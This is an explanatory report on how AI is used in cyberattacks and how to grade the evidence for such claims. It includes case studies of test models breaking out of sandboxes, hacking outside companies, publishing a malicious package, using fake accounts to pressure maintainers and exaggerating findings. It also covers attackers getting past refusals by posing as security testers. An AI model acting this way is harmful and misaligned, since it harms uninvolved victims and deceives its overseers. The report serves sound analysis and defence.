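# AI in real-world hacking: the evidence, the costs and the safeguards

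## How a computer intrusion works and what AI can do in one

A computer intrusion is unauthorized entry into someone else's computer system, usually to steal data, extort money or spy. Since 2024, AI companies, security firms and governments have published accounts of AI use by threat actors, the people and groups, criminal or state-backed, who carry out or prepare attacks. "Hackers used AI" can mean that someone asked a chatbot to tidy the English in a fraudulent email, or that someone gave a piece of software the name of a company and it stole the company's files overnight.

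The effect of cutting off an attacker's access to AI depends on what they used it for. An attacker who loses a chatbot's help with an email can still write a clumsier one, and the victim is probably no safer. But if the attacker relied on AI for the break-in itself, they may lack the skill or time to do it any other way, so cutting off the AI might have prevented the attack. These degrees of AI involvement are usually called assisted, semi-autonomous and autonomous, and a claim of autonomy needs much more proof than a claim of assistance.

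### Chatbots, agents and harnesses

The AI in these accounts is nearly always a language model, a program that is trained on huge quantities of text and code and that produces new text in response to the text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. Providers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that run models and can see and block their use. They count tokens to measure and bill for that use. A chatbot is a model that a person uses through a chat window. The person types a question, reads the answer and carries out any further steps.

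An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can issue commands, read the results and choose the next step. According to Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, a model alone is not an agent, because it lacks the memory to carry a task from one call to the next and the tools to act. The harness, which is the software around the model, provides both, gives the model instructions and links its steps together. It also determines which actions the agent may take without a person's approval, and when it should retry or stop.

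Suppose an attacker wants to know which machines share a network. A chatbot can supply a command and explain it, but the attacker has to run it, read the output and decide what to try next. An agent runs the command itself, reads the list of machines and picks one. The attacker only has to set the goal and perhaps approve the riskier steps.

News stories tend to name the model and leave out the harness. Gertler and colleagues gathered tests of programming work in which the same model scored several times higher in one harness than in another. An attacker with an ordinary model and a good harness may therefore get further than one with a better model and a poor harness, and some of the AI's apparent skill may be that of whoever built the harness. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a study by Anthropic staff of accounts the company had banned. They expect that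 as more attackers ask models for the same sorts of help, the harness, which they call scaffolding, will become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest.

### One company, from first look to ransom note

Security professionals divide an intrusion into stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a seven-stage model that the defence company Lockheed Martin devised. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a more detailed list, ATT&CK, with fourteen headings from reconnaissance to impact. Real attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones, but the order is a fair guide to what has to happen.

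Tarn Valves is an invented manufacturer with three hundred employees and an IT staff of four. An attacker begins with reconnaissance, learning what Tarn has and what it shows publicly: its websites, the page where staff log in from home, the names of managers and suppliers, and a job advertisement that mentions the software it runs. A chatbot can summarise whatever the attacker pastes into it and explain what an unfamiliar product does. In Google's records of attempted misuse, Rodriguez and colleagues found requests for this kind of help with researching a target's infrastructure, its staff and publicly reported software flaws.

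An agent can also do the collecting, and can do it about as easily for a thousand companies as for one. A firm like Tarn once had some protection because it was of little interest to attackers, but automation weakens that protection. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that small and mid-sized companies no longer need to be valuable individually to become targets, because an automated campaign can include them along with everyone else.

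Next the attacker needs a way in. An employee can provide one by typing a password into a fake login page, with no technical flaw involved. But suppose that Tarn's remote-access software has a vulnerability, a weakness that an outsider can use. Its maker announced the flaw three weeks ago and released a patch, an update that fixes it, but Tarn's four IT people have not yet installed it. The attacker only has to find out that the patch is missing. A zero-day is worse, because attackers can use the flaw before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix, so installing every update promptly would not protect Tarn. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the ordinary case, in which a fix has been published, as a race between system owners, who must apply it, and attackers, who learn of the flaw from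 the same announcement.

Here a chatbot can explain the announcement and identify the versions it concerns. An agent can check Tarn's login page against a catalogue of such announcements, or search a program's source code for a flaw that nobody has reported. Models read code well, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that good results on tests with the source code in view do not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see.

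To use a vulnerability, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it to gain access. A chatbot can help to write or repair one, but each time the exploit fails, the attacker has to copy the error message back into the chat and ask again, which limits the work to human speed. An agent can run the code, read the error, change something and try again until the exploit works or the budget runs out. A working exploit lets the attacker give commands to one machine at the edge of Tarn's network. That machine probably holds nothing of interest, and the attacker will usually set up a way back in if Tarn restarts it.

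The intruder first looks for other people's passwords on that machine. A chatbot can explain what an unfamiliar file is and whether it might contain account details, while an agent can search the machine, try the passwords it finds and record what each account gives access to. The attack then becomes harder for Tarn to detect, because an intruder with a working password looks much like an employee who has logged in.

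With those accounts the attacker starts on lateral movement, going from the first machine to others in the same network: the file server, the backups and the system that controls everyone's access. Intrusions become long at this stage. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, notes that real attacks chain together dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, and that human experts need many hours, days or even weeks for them. Each step depends on the results of the last. An attacker using a chatbot must describe the new situation each time and may leave out an important detail, whereas an agent works directly from the output. Guru and colleagues regard the move from preparing tools with AI to acting with it inside a live network as a key sign of how much the AI is doing for an attacker. It helps to look for this difference in any account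 of an attack, because the same headline can cover both malicious code that a model wrote beforehand and a model giving commands on Tarn's file server during the attack.

The attacker next copies the data. Tarn has perhaps a million files, and the attacker has to find the few thousand that matter, such as design drawings, contracts and the payroll. Sorting documents is routine work for a model, and Rodriguez and colleagues saw attackers use models to pick out sensitive documents from large stores. An attacker using a chatbot must first get the documents out and then feed them in, but an agent can sort them in place and copy only the valuable ones. Copying fewer files may also make the theft less conspicuous.

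A criminal now turns the access into money. One way is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminal can also threaten to publish stolen files, sell the data, or sell the access to another gang. A chatbot can write the ransom note in good English and work out from Tarn's own accounts how much the company could afford. An agent could deliver the demand and answer Tarn's replies. Somebody still has to launder the payment, which has little to do with computers.

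A single AI agent can carry out the stages of an intrusion in sequence, at least under favourable conditions. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said attackers still needed people involved because agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors. Those weaknesses have since become less of an obstacle. In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken through a simulated company network with strong security controls, without human help and by routes that its designers had not planted. The institute had switched off the models' protections against misuse for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of the same test, adds that no security team was watching the network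 and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Establishing whether an agent carried out all the stages of an attack on a particular real company would require evidence from that attack.

The attack on Tarn used old methods. Criminals were exploiting unpatched software and reusing stolen passwords long before language models existed. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects many more incidents because attackers can now find and use long-neglected flaws on a far larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

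### Criminals and states

The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but will very probably make them faster and more efficient. Their goals differ a good deal from group to group.

Criminals want profit, and most don't care which victim it comes from. If Tarn has installed its patch, the gang moves on to the next company on the list. It attacks many targets and most attempts fail, so the few victims that pay must cover the cost of the rest. The gang can use methods that are easy to notice, because a ransom demand reveals the break-in anyway.

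A state group usually wants access to a specific target, such as a ministry, a telephone network or a weapons laboratory. It might target Tarn Valves only because Tarn supplies a naval shipyard. If the first attempt fails, the group tries another route, for months if necessary, because it cannot simply switch to another shipyard. It does not have to earn back what it spends. It often needs secrecy, because if the victim notices the intrusion, the group loses its access and may reveal what its government was looking for.

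These groups overlap. North Korea hacks both to raise revenue despite sanctions and to gather intelligence, according to the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*. Hackers for hire work for whoever pays them. Still, an attacker's aims are the best starting point for asking what would hold them back.

### Money and safeguards

Money might be one limit on what attackers do with AI. An agent uses tokens at every turn of its loop, both to write commands and to read their output, and a long intrusion takes many turns. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study from the AI Security Institute, found that agents got further when they could use more computing. The relation was log-linear, so each equal gain required multiplying the computing by the same factor. If going from one unit of computing to ten gets an agent a few steps further into a network, getting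 the same gain again means going from ten units to a hundred.

In simple terms, an attempt is worth making for a criminal only if the chance of success times the likely payment exceeds the cost of the attempt. That cost includes the tokens used on every company on the list, including those that never pay. A state group targeting a single shipyard can overlook a cost per target that would ruin a gang attacking thousands of small firms. But AI also replaces wages and months of work, and these savings have to be weighed against the token bill. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI is dangerous mainly because it lowers the cost of stages of an attack that used to need scarce experts and a lot of time, an expense that kept complicated attacks in the hands of well-funded groups.

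Safeguards, the measures a provider takes to prevent misuse, are the other possible limit. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, detecting and blocking such requests automatically, banning accounts, and restricting the most capable models to customers the provider has checked. Providers cannot block every question about hacking, because Tarn's own IT staff might ask a model whether their remote-access software has a known flaw, and an attacker might ask the same thing in the same words. Attackers also look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Or they can use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do or ban their accounts. Safeguards on a company's best model therefore hinder an attacker only to the extent that the freely available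 models are worse or harder to use.

Bans and monitoring by AI providers affect criminals and states differently. A banned gang loses time and has to open a new account, and these delays add up over many targets. But the gang may not have to get around the safeguards itself. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to concentrate on doing so and to sell the resulting tools as a service to less skilled ones. A single jailbreak could then serve many buyers. A state group may worry less about being banned than about leaving a record of its activity. Whatever its operators send to a provider's model passes through the computers of a company, quite possibly a foreign one, whose investigators may read it and tell the victim. A group that can afford the hardware might well accept a weaker model on its own machines to avoid leaving that record.

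## Stating the claim and grading the evidence

Suppose a newspaper reports that AI hacked Tarn Valves, the invented manufacturer. The headline contains at least five claims: someone broke into Tarn's systems, they meant harm, they used AI, the AI did a stated part of the work, and the attack would have been less successful, or would not have happened, without it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but readers who see good evidence for one tend to believe the rest.

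Tarn usually has the best evidence of the intrusion itself, because it has the login records and the altered files. An attacker's chat with a model about Tarn shows at most that somebody planned a break-in. Showing harmful intent requires evidence about the people behind the attack, such as a ransom demand or a server that investigators can link to a known gang. Tarn's own records may not be enough to show intent, because the commands run by a tester Tarn hired look much like a criminal's.

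The direct evidence of AI use is an AI provider's records of accounts, prompts and outputs (telemetry), prompts that investigators recover from an attacker's machine, or a malicious program that contacts a model while it runs. The speed of an attack is only a hint, because ordinary scripts are fast too.

It is harder to show how much of the work the AI did. Tarn's server records which commands arrived and when, but not whether a person approved each one before the agent sent it. The provider can see the person's instructions, but its only evidence of what happened inside Tarn's network may be the agent's own output. Anyone who claims that AI did nine tenths of an attack needs both records, or a good reason why one is enough.

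AI made a difference to an attack if it gave the attacker uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. Nobody can observe the attack that would have happened without AI, so the evidence is indirect, such as what the same gang managed before it had the model. Even proof that an agent ran the whole attack would not establish uplift. If Tarn had left a well-known flaw unpatched for three weeks, a competent criminal with an old script might have got in just as easily.

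### An intrusion with no criminal behind it

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model the agent used, and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. It reported the attack to the police. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

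The day after that article, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had reduced their refusals and run them without the automatic blocking applied to customers' requests. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. The models found a zero-day in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the exercises, and broke in to get them.

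According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's later technical report found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face correctly concluded that an AI agent had carried out an intrusion. It wrongly treated the agent as a criminal's tool, and both of its guesses about the safeguards were wrong because the developer had loosened them itself. A longer log would not have helped, because the 17,000 events recorded what the agent did, which would not necessarily show who had started it or why.

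The incident is still strong evidence of what AI agents can do. OpenAI points out that the models found new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had doubted that test results would carry over to those conditions. The incident is much weaker evidence of what criminals do. OpenAI's models had their safeguards reduced and, by the company's account, used a substantial amount of computing to get out. A gang would have to obtain a comparable model and pay to run it.

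### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, and in September the company disclosed a fourth incident. All four happened in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

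- **January 2026.** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has investigated this incident less closely than the others.
- **Claude Opus 4.7.** The exercise had a fictional target whose name matched a real company's web address, a naming error that Irregular later acknowledged, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). In four runs the model attacked the real company. It took passwords, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real and carried on anyway.
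- **Claude Mythos 5.** The model published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from it to get into the company's database.
- **An unreleased research model.** It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later reran the model from points in that attack and found that it usually kept going.

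The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. These intrusions might never have become public if the company had not checked its own records, so a lack of complaints from victims is poor evidence that nothing happened.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which roughly means a model not behaving as its developers intend, because Claude had believed the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 attack, varying the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames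 biased reasoning and recklessness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is investigating independently. Anthropic revised its account within six weeks even though it had a full transcript of every run, including the model's written reasoning, which is far more evidence than an outsider has when inferring an attacker's purpose from a victim's logs.

These cases don't belong in a count of criminal attacks, but the companies may still be to blame for them. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant, argues in Lake's *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (2026), an article in *Fortune*, that a company whose AI hacks someone should be criminally responsible. A reader can accept his argument and still count a company's accident separately from a gang's extortion.

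### Demonstrations and authorised tests

In late August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Its researchers found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Ransomware normally carries its harmful code ready-made, but PromptLock had an open-weight model write code to search, copy and encrypt the victim's files as the program ran. ESET said from the start that it had not seen the program in any real attack and that it looked like a proof of concept, which the phrase "first AI-powered ransomware" does not convey.

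About a week later ESET added that academic researchers had been in touch, and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. The researchers, engineers at New York University, had built the program to find out whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET maintained that this was still the first known example of its kind, which is a fair description of the technology. The evidence of AI use was about as direct as it can be, since the program could not work without a model, but the case involved no victim and no criminal.

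Authorised tests cause a similar confusion, because companies pay specialists to attack them with the tools that criminals use. Finding a security tester's tool therefore does little to show whether an attack was a test or a crime. Hugging Face noticed that its intruder seemed to run on a harness made for security research, and the agent turned out to come from a test, but not one that Hugging Face had agreed to. Lake reports that a hacker used ARTEX, an agent made for penetration testing (authorised break-ins), between late September and early October 2026.

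An AI agent can also do things during a test that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in July 2026. The agent tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project on GitHub, then used fake accounts to press the project's volunteers to accept it, but they refused.

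Public lists often mix different kinds of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Claude's test accidents close to a suspected Chinese theft of Taiwanese personnel records. That makes sense for its purpose, but counting its entries would overstate how many hackers use AI.

### What "confirmed" means

The security writer Daniel Miessler runs a tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), that collects published reports of attacks involving AI and grades each on its evidence.

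| Grade | Who reports the AI use | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator | A statement that the operation used AI, with something to back it up: the provider's telemetry, prompts that investigators recovered, a recording, forensic findings, or malware that contacts a language model |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency | An inference from what the attackers left behind, such as code or comments that a model appears to have written, without direct observation |
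| Suspected | Anyone, including the attacker | AI use is plausible, but the support is thin: one secondary source, the attacker's own claim, or a second-hand account |

The grades are useful because they separate accounts by people who saw the AI at work from accounts by people who inferred that it was used. They also rank hearsay lowest, so ten newspapers repeating the same story does not raise an attack's grade.

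"Confirmed" is a weaker grade than it sounds, because one company's statement is enough for it. If the evidence is the company's own telemetry, outsiders usually cannot check it. Of the tracker's 289 entries, 146 are confirmed but only 57 have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 confirmed entries lack a second one. If a disinterested firm examined the attacker's code and published enough for others to repeat the work, a "strong" case may well deserve more trust than a "confirmed" one that nobody else can examine.

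The grade also covers only one of the five claims, that the operation used AI. The tracker records separately how much of the attack the AI ran. Its confirmed entries include the January 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, in which criminals used a faked video call to get an employee to send them money. AI mattered a good deal in that fraud, but nobody had to break into a computer. On 16 July, Hugging Face's disclosure would have met the test for "confirmed" because it was backed by a victim's statement and thousands of log entries, even though the malicious attacker it described did not exist.

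### What each publisher gains

Providers have the best view of AI use, and they have several reasons to publish. A disclosure shows that the company watches for misuse, and reporting a formidable attack also advertises the model. In its post on Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted a serious failure, but it also wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to its models. In July Anthropic listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage, and included the explanation it later withdrew. The admissions are easy to believe, since neither company had much reason to invent a break-in by its own models, but their accounts of why it happened deserve more caution.

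Security firms see many victims and can compare one attack with another, but they also sell protection. Elastic published an analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion that matches each stage to a detection rule in its own products. Richard Werner, a consultant at the security firm Trend Micro, wrote in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that the long-feared "agentic attacker" had arrived. He explains only later in the piece that the agent came from a company's internal test. Ross McKerchar of Sophos, another security firm, called the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Sophos sells those basics, so he has an interest too, but his reading fits OpenAI's account better than Werner's does.

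A victim knows its own systems, but it may find it less embarrassing to blame an advanced AI than to admit that it forgot to install an update. It may also have a cause to promote. Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, reported that commercial models had refused to analyse its attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and that it had used an open-weight model instead. It advised others to keep such a model ready, which seems sound.

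Governments can have intelligence that nobody else has, but they can also have reasons to warn the public, justify a budget or accuse a rival. Sometimes they only repeat what a company has said. For example, *Claude from Anthropic stops the first agentic cyberattack thanks to early detection*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, retells Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, a 2025 spying campaign. Because it credits the findings to Anthropic's own investigation, it doesn't count as a second source.

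Attackers have the least reason to be accurate about their use of AI. Some boast about it to frighten victims or to sell tools to other criminals. Others presumably keep quiet because a provider that learns of the misuse may close their accounts.

### A checklist and a Spanish case

Six questions cover most of what a reader needs to ask of a report that AI hacked someone:

1. Who says that a break-in happened, and could they know?
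2. What rules out a demonstration, an authorised test or an accident?
3. What did anyone observe that shows AI use, and can others check it?
4. Which steps did the AI carry out, and who could see what the humans did?
5. What could the same attacker have done without AI?
6. How many of the accounts go back to one source, and what does that source gain?

In September 2026 several news outlets reported an AI attack in Spain. Fadilpašić (2026) stated it as fact in the headline, *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files*, and noted underneath that an investigation was under way. Vázquez Paredes (2026), in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado*, reproduces the fullest account, a report from the news agency EFE. According to that report, an organisation told Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, that an AI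 agent using a well-known language model had logged in to its system, searched the application for flaws on its own, altered personal data and opened invoices.

The break-in is quite likely real. The organisation can see its own records, and few organisations would report themselves to a regulator without good reason. But European law generally gives them only 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, so a first notification often contains guesses. The agency warned that it had received its information from the affected organisation and still had to analyse it.

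Nobody has named a culprit. Qué!'s *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (2026) reported that neither the victim nor the model was known. The agency said that a third party "habría utilizado" ("reportedly used") an agent, a Spanish verb form for unverified claims. It did not explain how the agent got a working login, which could have come from a stolen password, an insider or an account that anyone could open. Given the events of July, the incident could also have been an AI company's stray test.

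The evidence of AI use is the weakest. An organisation under attack sees the requests reaching its server but not normally the prompts behind them. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events and could not tell which model was involved, so it would be good to know how the Spanish organisation could. Perhaps the agent identified itself or left some of its instructions behind. The claim that the agent worked autonomously is also hard to verify, because a person approving each step could produce the same records.

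The agency believes that AI makes known techniques faster and more adaptable but does not create new threats. This view concerns attacks in general, and no published detail shows that this intruder needed an AI agent.

The number of articles adds little evidence because RTVE's *La autoridad española de protección de datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (2026) also carries EFE's text. Both headlines wrongly say that Spain's data protection agency reported the attack, when it had received the report. The agency also has an interest in the case. Its deputy director used it to urge organisations to include AI attacks in their risk assessments, though the agency also cautioned that one notification does not establish a trend.

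The case seems to meet the tracker's criteria for "suspected" for now. A victim's statement could raise it to "confirmed", but only if evidence came with it, and the public has just a second-hand account of the statement. A careful headline would have been "Spanish organisation reports data breach and blames AI agent".

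## Reading what AI companies report from their own logs

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used ChatGPT to look things up, translate technical papers, fix code and draft fraudulent emails. OpenAI closed their accounts. Victims could hardly have discovered this use themselves, because translating a paper with ChatGPT leaves no trace on the victim's computers. By the time it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of accounts, including those used for scams and propaganda as well as hacking.

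### What a provider can see

When an attacker uses an agent to attack Tarn Valves, the model usually runs on the provider's computers and the harness on the attacker's. The provider can therefore keep the attacker's instructions, every command the model generated and every result the harness sent back. It also knows when each request arrived and which account paid for it.

The provider may not be able to tell from those results whether the attack is real, because someone practising on a copy of Tarn's network might send it much the same text as someone inside the real one. The model may also wrongly report that it has found a working password, and a provider that trusts the model's summaries will repeat the mistake.

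An AI company's logs record only what an attacker does with that company's models. The attacker may do some steps by hand and others with a rival company's model or an open-weight one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors rarely stick to one platform and may use different models at different points in an operation.

Even the name on the account may not be the real user's. Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a password-like code that charges the use to its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from Anthropic's legitimate customers. Some people may not know whose model they are using. According to Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*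 (2026), Anthropic accuses two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and passing off its answers as their own. One of those customers was probably connected to the Chinese army.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent ten days tracing the campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002, and banned accounts as it found them. It published the full account in November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

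The attackers had built a harness that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers overcame Claude's refusals by posing as security testers. The harness also tracked progress and moved the attack from one stage to the next. The attackers broke in mostly with free, widely available testing tools and wrote little malware of their own.

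| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at the same time | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Lateral movement | Collected passwords and keys and worked out what each one opened | Authorised their use, especially on sensitive systems |
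| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Record-keeping | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. It based this on the volume, pace and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. It also noticed a large mismatch between the data going into Claude and the text coming out, and concluded that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

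A rate of several prompts a second is good evidence of automation, because nobody types that fast. It is weaker evidence for a particular percentage, since Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. Its account gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In the other, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed between 1% and 14% of the working time. Their share would be larger if we counted important decisions instead, because they picked the targets and approved each escalation. Neither example includes the time it took to build the harness.

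The approvals may also have been less strict than they sound. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account for later use and downloaded its results before the operator reviewed anything.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The same fault makes the logs harder to interpret, because they include the false claims Claude made to the operators. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the successful intrusions, but did not explain how. Confirmation from the victims would be much better evidence than Claude's own reports of success.

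The public has even less evidence for the attribution to China. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but the full account contains no evidence that would let a reader judge this. Anthropic described the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and the targets were ones a spy agency might choose. But by September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, which weakens the case for inferring a government's involvement from professional work. It also referred to the 2025 campaign as the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group, which may only be looser wording but better describes what outsiders know.

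### The critics and the later evidence

Critics soon objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Security firms normally accompany a report like this with indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that let other organisations search their own records for the same attacker. Anthropic published no indicators, code samples or network recordings. If Tarn's IT staff had read the report in November 2025, they would have learned that AI agents were attacking companies, but not how to find out whether Tarn had been attacked.

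Publishing file fingerprints would have been of limited use because the attackers relied on tools that legitimate testers also use. But the attacks must have come from some internet addresses, and publishing a list of them might have helped. Anthropic shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account, but none have done so publicly.

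Critics also asked why Chinese spies would send their plans to an American company when they had many Chinese models to choose from. A state group has good reason to avoid leaving such a record, which makes the attribution more surprising. But it could still be right, because Claude may have been enough of an improvement to justify the risk, or the operators may have been careless.

A third reason for suspicion is Anthropic's commercial interest. It ended its account by urging security teams to use AI for defence, and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. But Anthropic also reported that Claude had invented passwords, which a company that wanted only to advertise would probably have left out.

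OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone directing them. This largely settles whether an attack like GTG-1002 is possible, so readers can no longer dismiss it on the grounds that agents aren't capable of it.

Other companies were slower to see state hackers working this way. In February 2026 CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that Google had found no state group using its Gemini models to automate large parts of an attack. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, suggested that spies might not want the speed of an AI agent if it made them easier to detect. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected Chinese group that had used ready-made AI agent software against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose between scanning tools and checked for flaws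 with little human supervision. Google described a narrower part of an intrusion than Anthropic did, but Google is a competitor with its own investigators.

Anthropic's reporting also improved. Its September 2026 cases include indicators of compromise, and one of the cases, GTG-20006, overlaps with Microsoft's findings. In that case, a Russian-speaking operator spied on Ukrainian and European governments and on drone manufacturers. The operator's agents monitored whether security products had recognised the group's malware, and rebuilt the malware when they had. The group also took over systems that run hotel guest wifi and used them to send malware to guests. Microsoft had described this method of theft and malware delivery in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Its report supports Anthropic's account of the hotel attacks but does not by itself confirm what Claude did in them.

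Press summaries can make such a case sound bigger. Otto wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations. Anthropic's count covered organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, so some may only have been planned targets. Anthropic did report definite thefts, including mail records from at least eight organisations.

Another September case involved GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations and ran Claude around the clock to look for flaws in security products. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. These details make the attribution to people in China much more convincing than the bare assertion about GTG-1002. They also show that Chinese hackers do use Claude,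 although a student may care less than an intelligence officer about what an American company can read.

We can't tell from any of this who the victims of GTG-1002 were, who ran it or whether the 80 to 90% estimate was right. The later cases make Anthropic's account more believable, but most of them also come from Anthropic.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic picks the cases in its threat reports because they are unusual. For a broader picture, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated detection and human investigators had found them. The researchers left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match to ATT&CK, MITRE's list of attack techniques. They wrote a summary of each remaining account's activity and extracted 13,873 observations of 482 techniques from the summaries.

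Most of the 832 account holders wanted help with preparation, with 574 (69%) using Claude to develop capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. These figures describe what people asked of Claude, which may be only part of what they did. Someone could have had Claude write malware and then moved through the victim's network by hand or with another model. Others might have gone on to lateral movement if Anthropic had banned them later.

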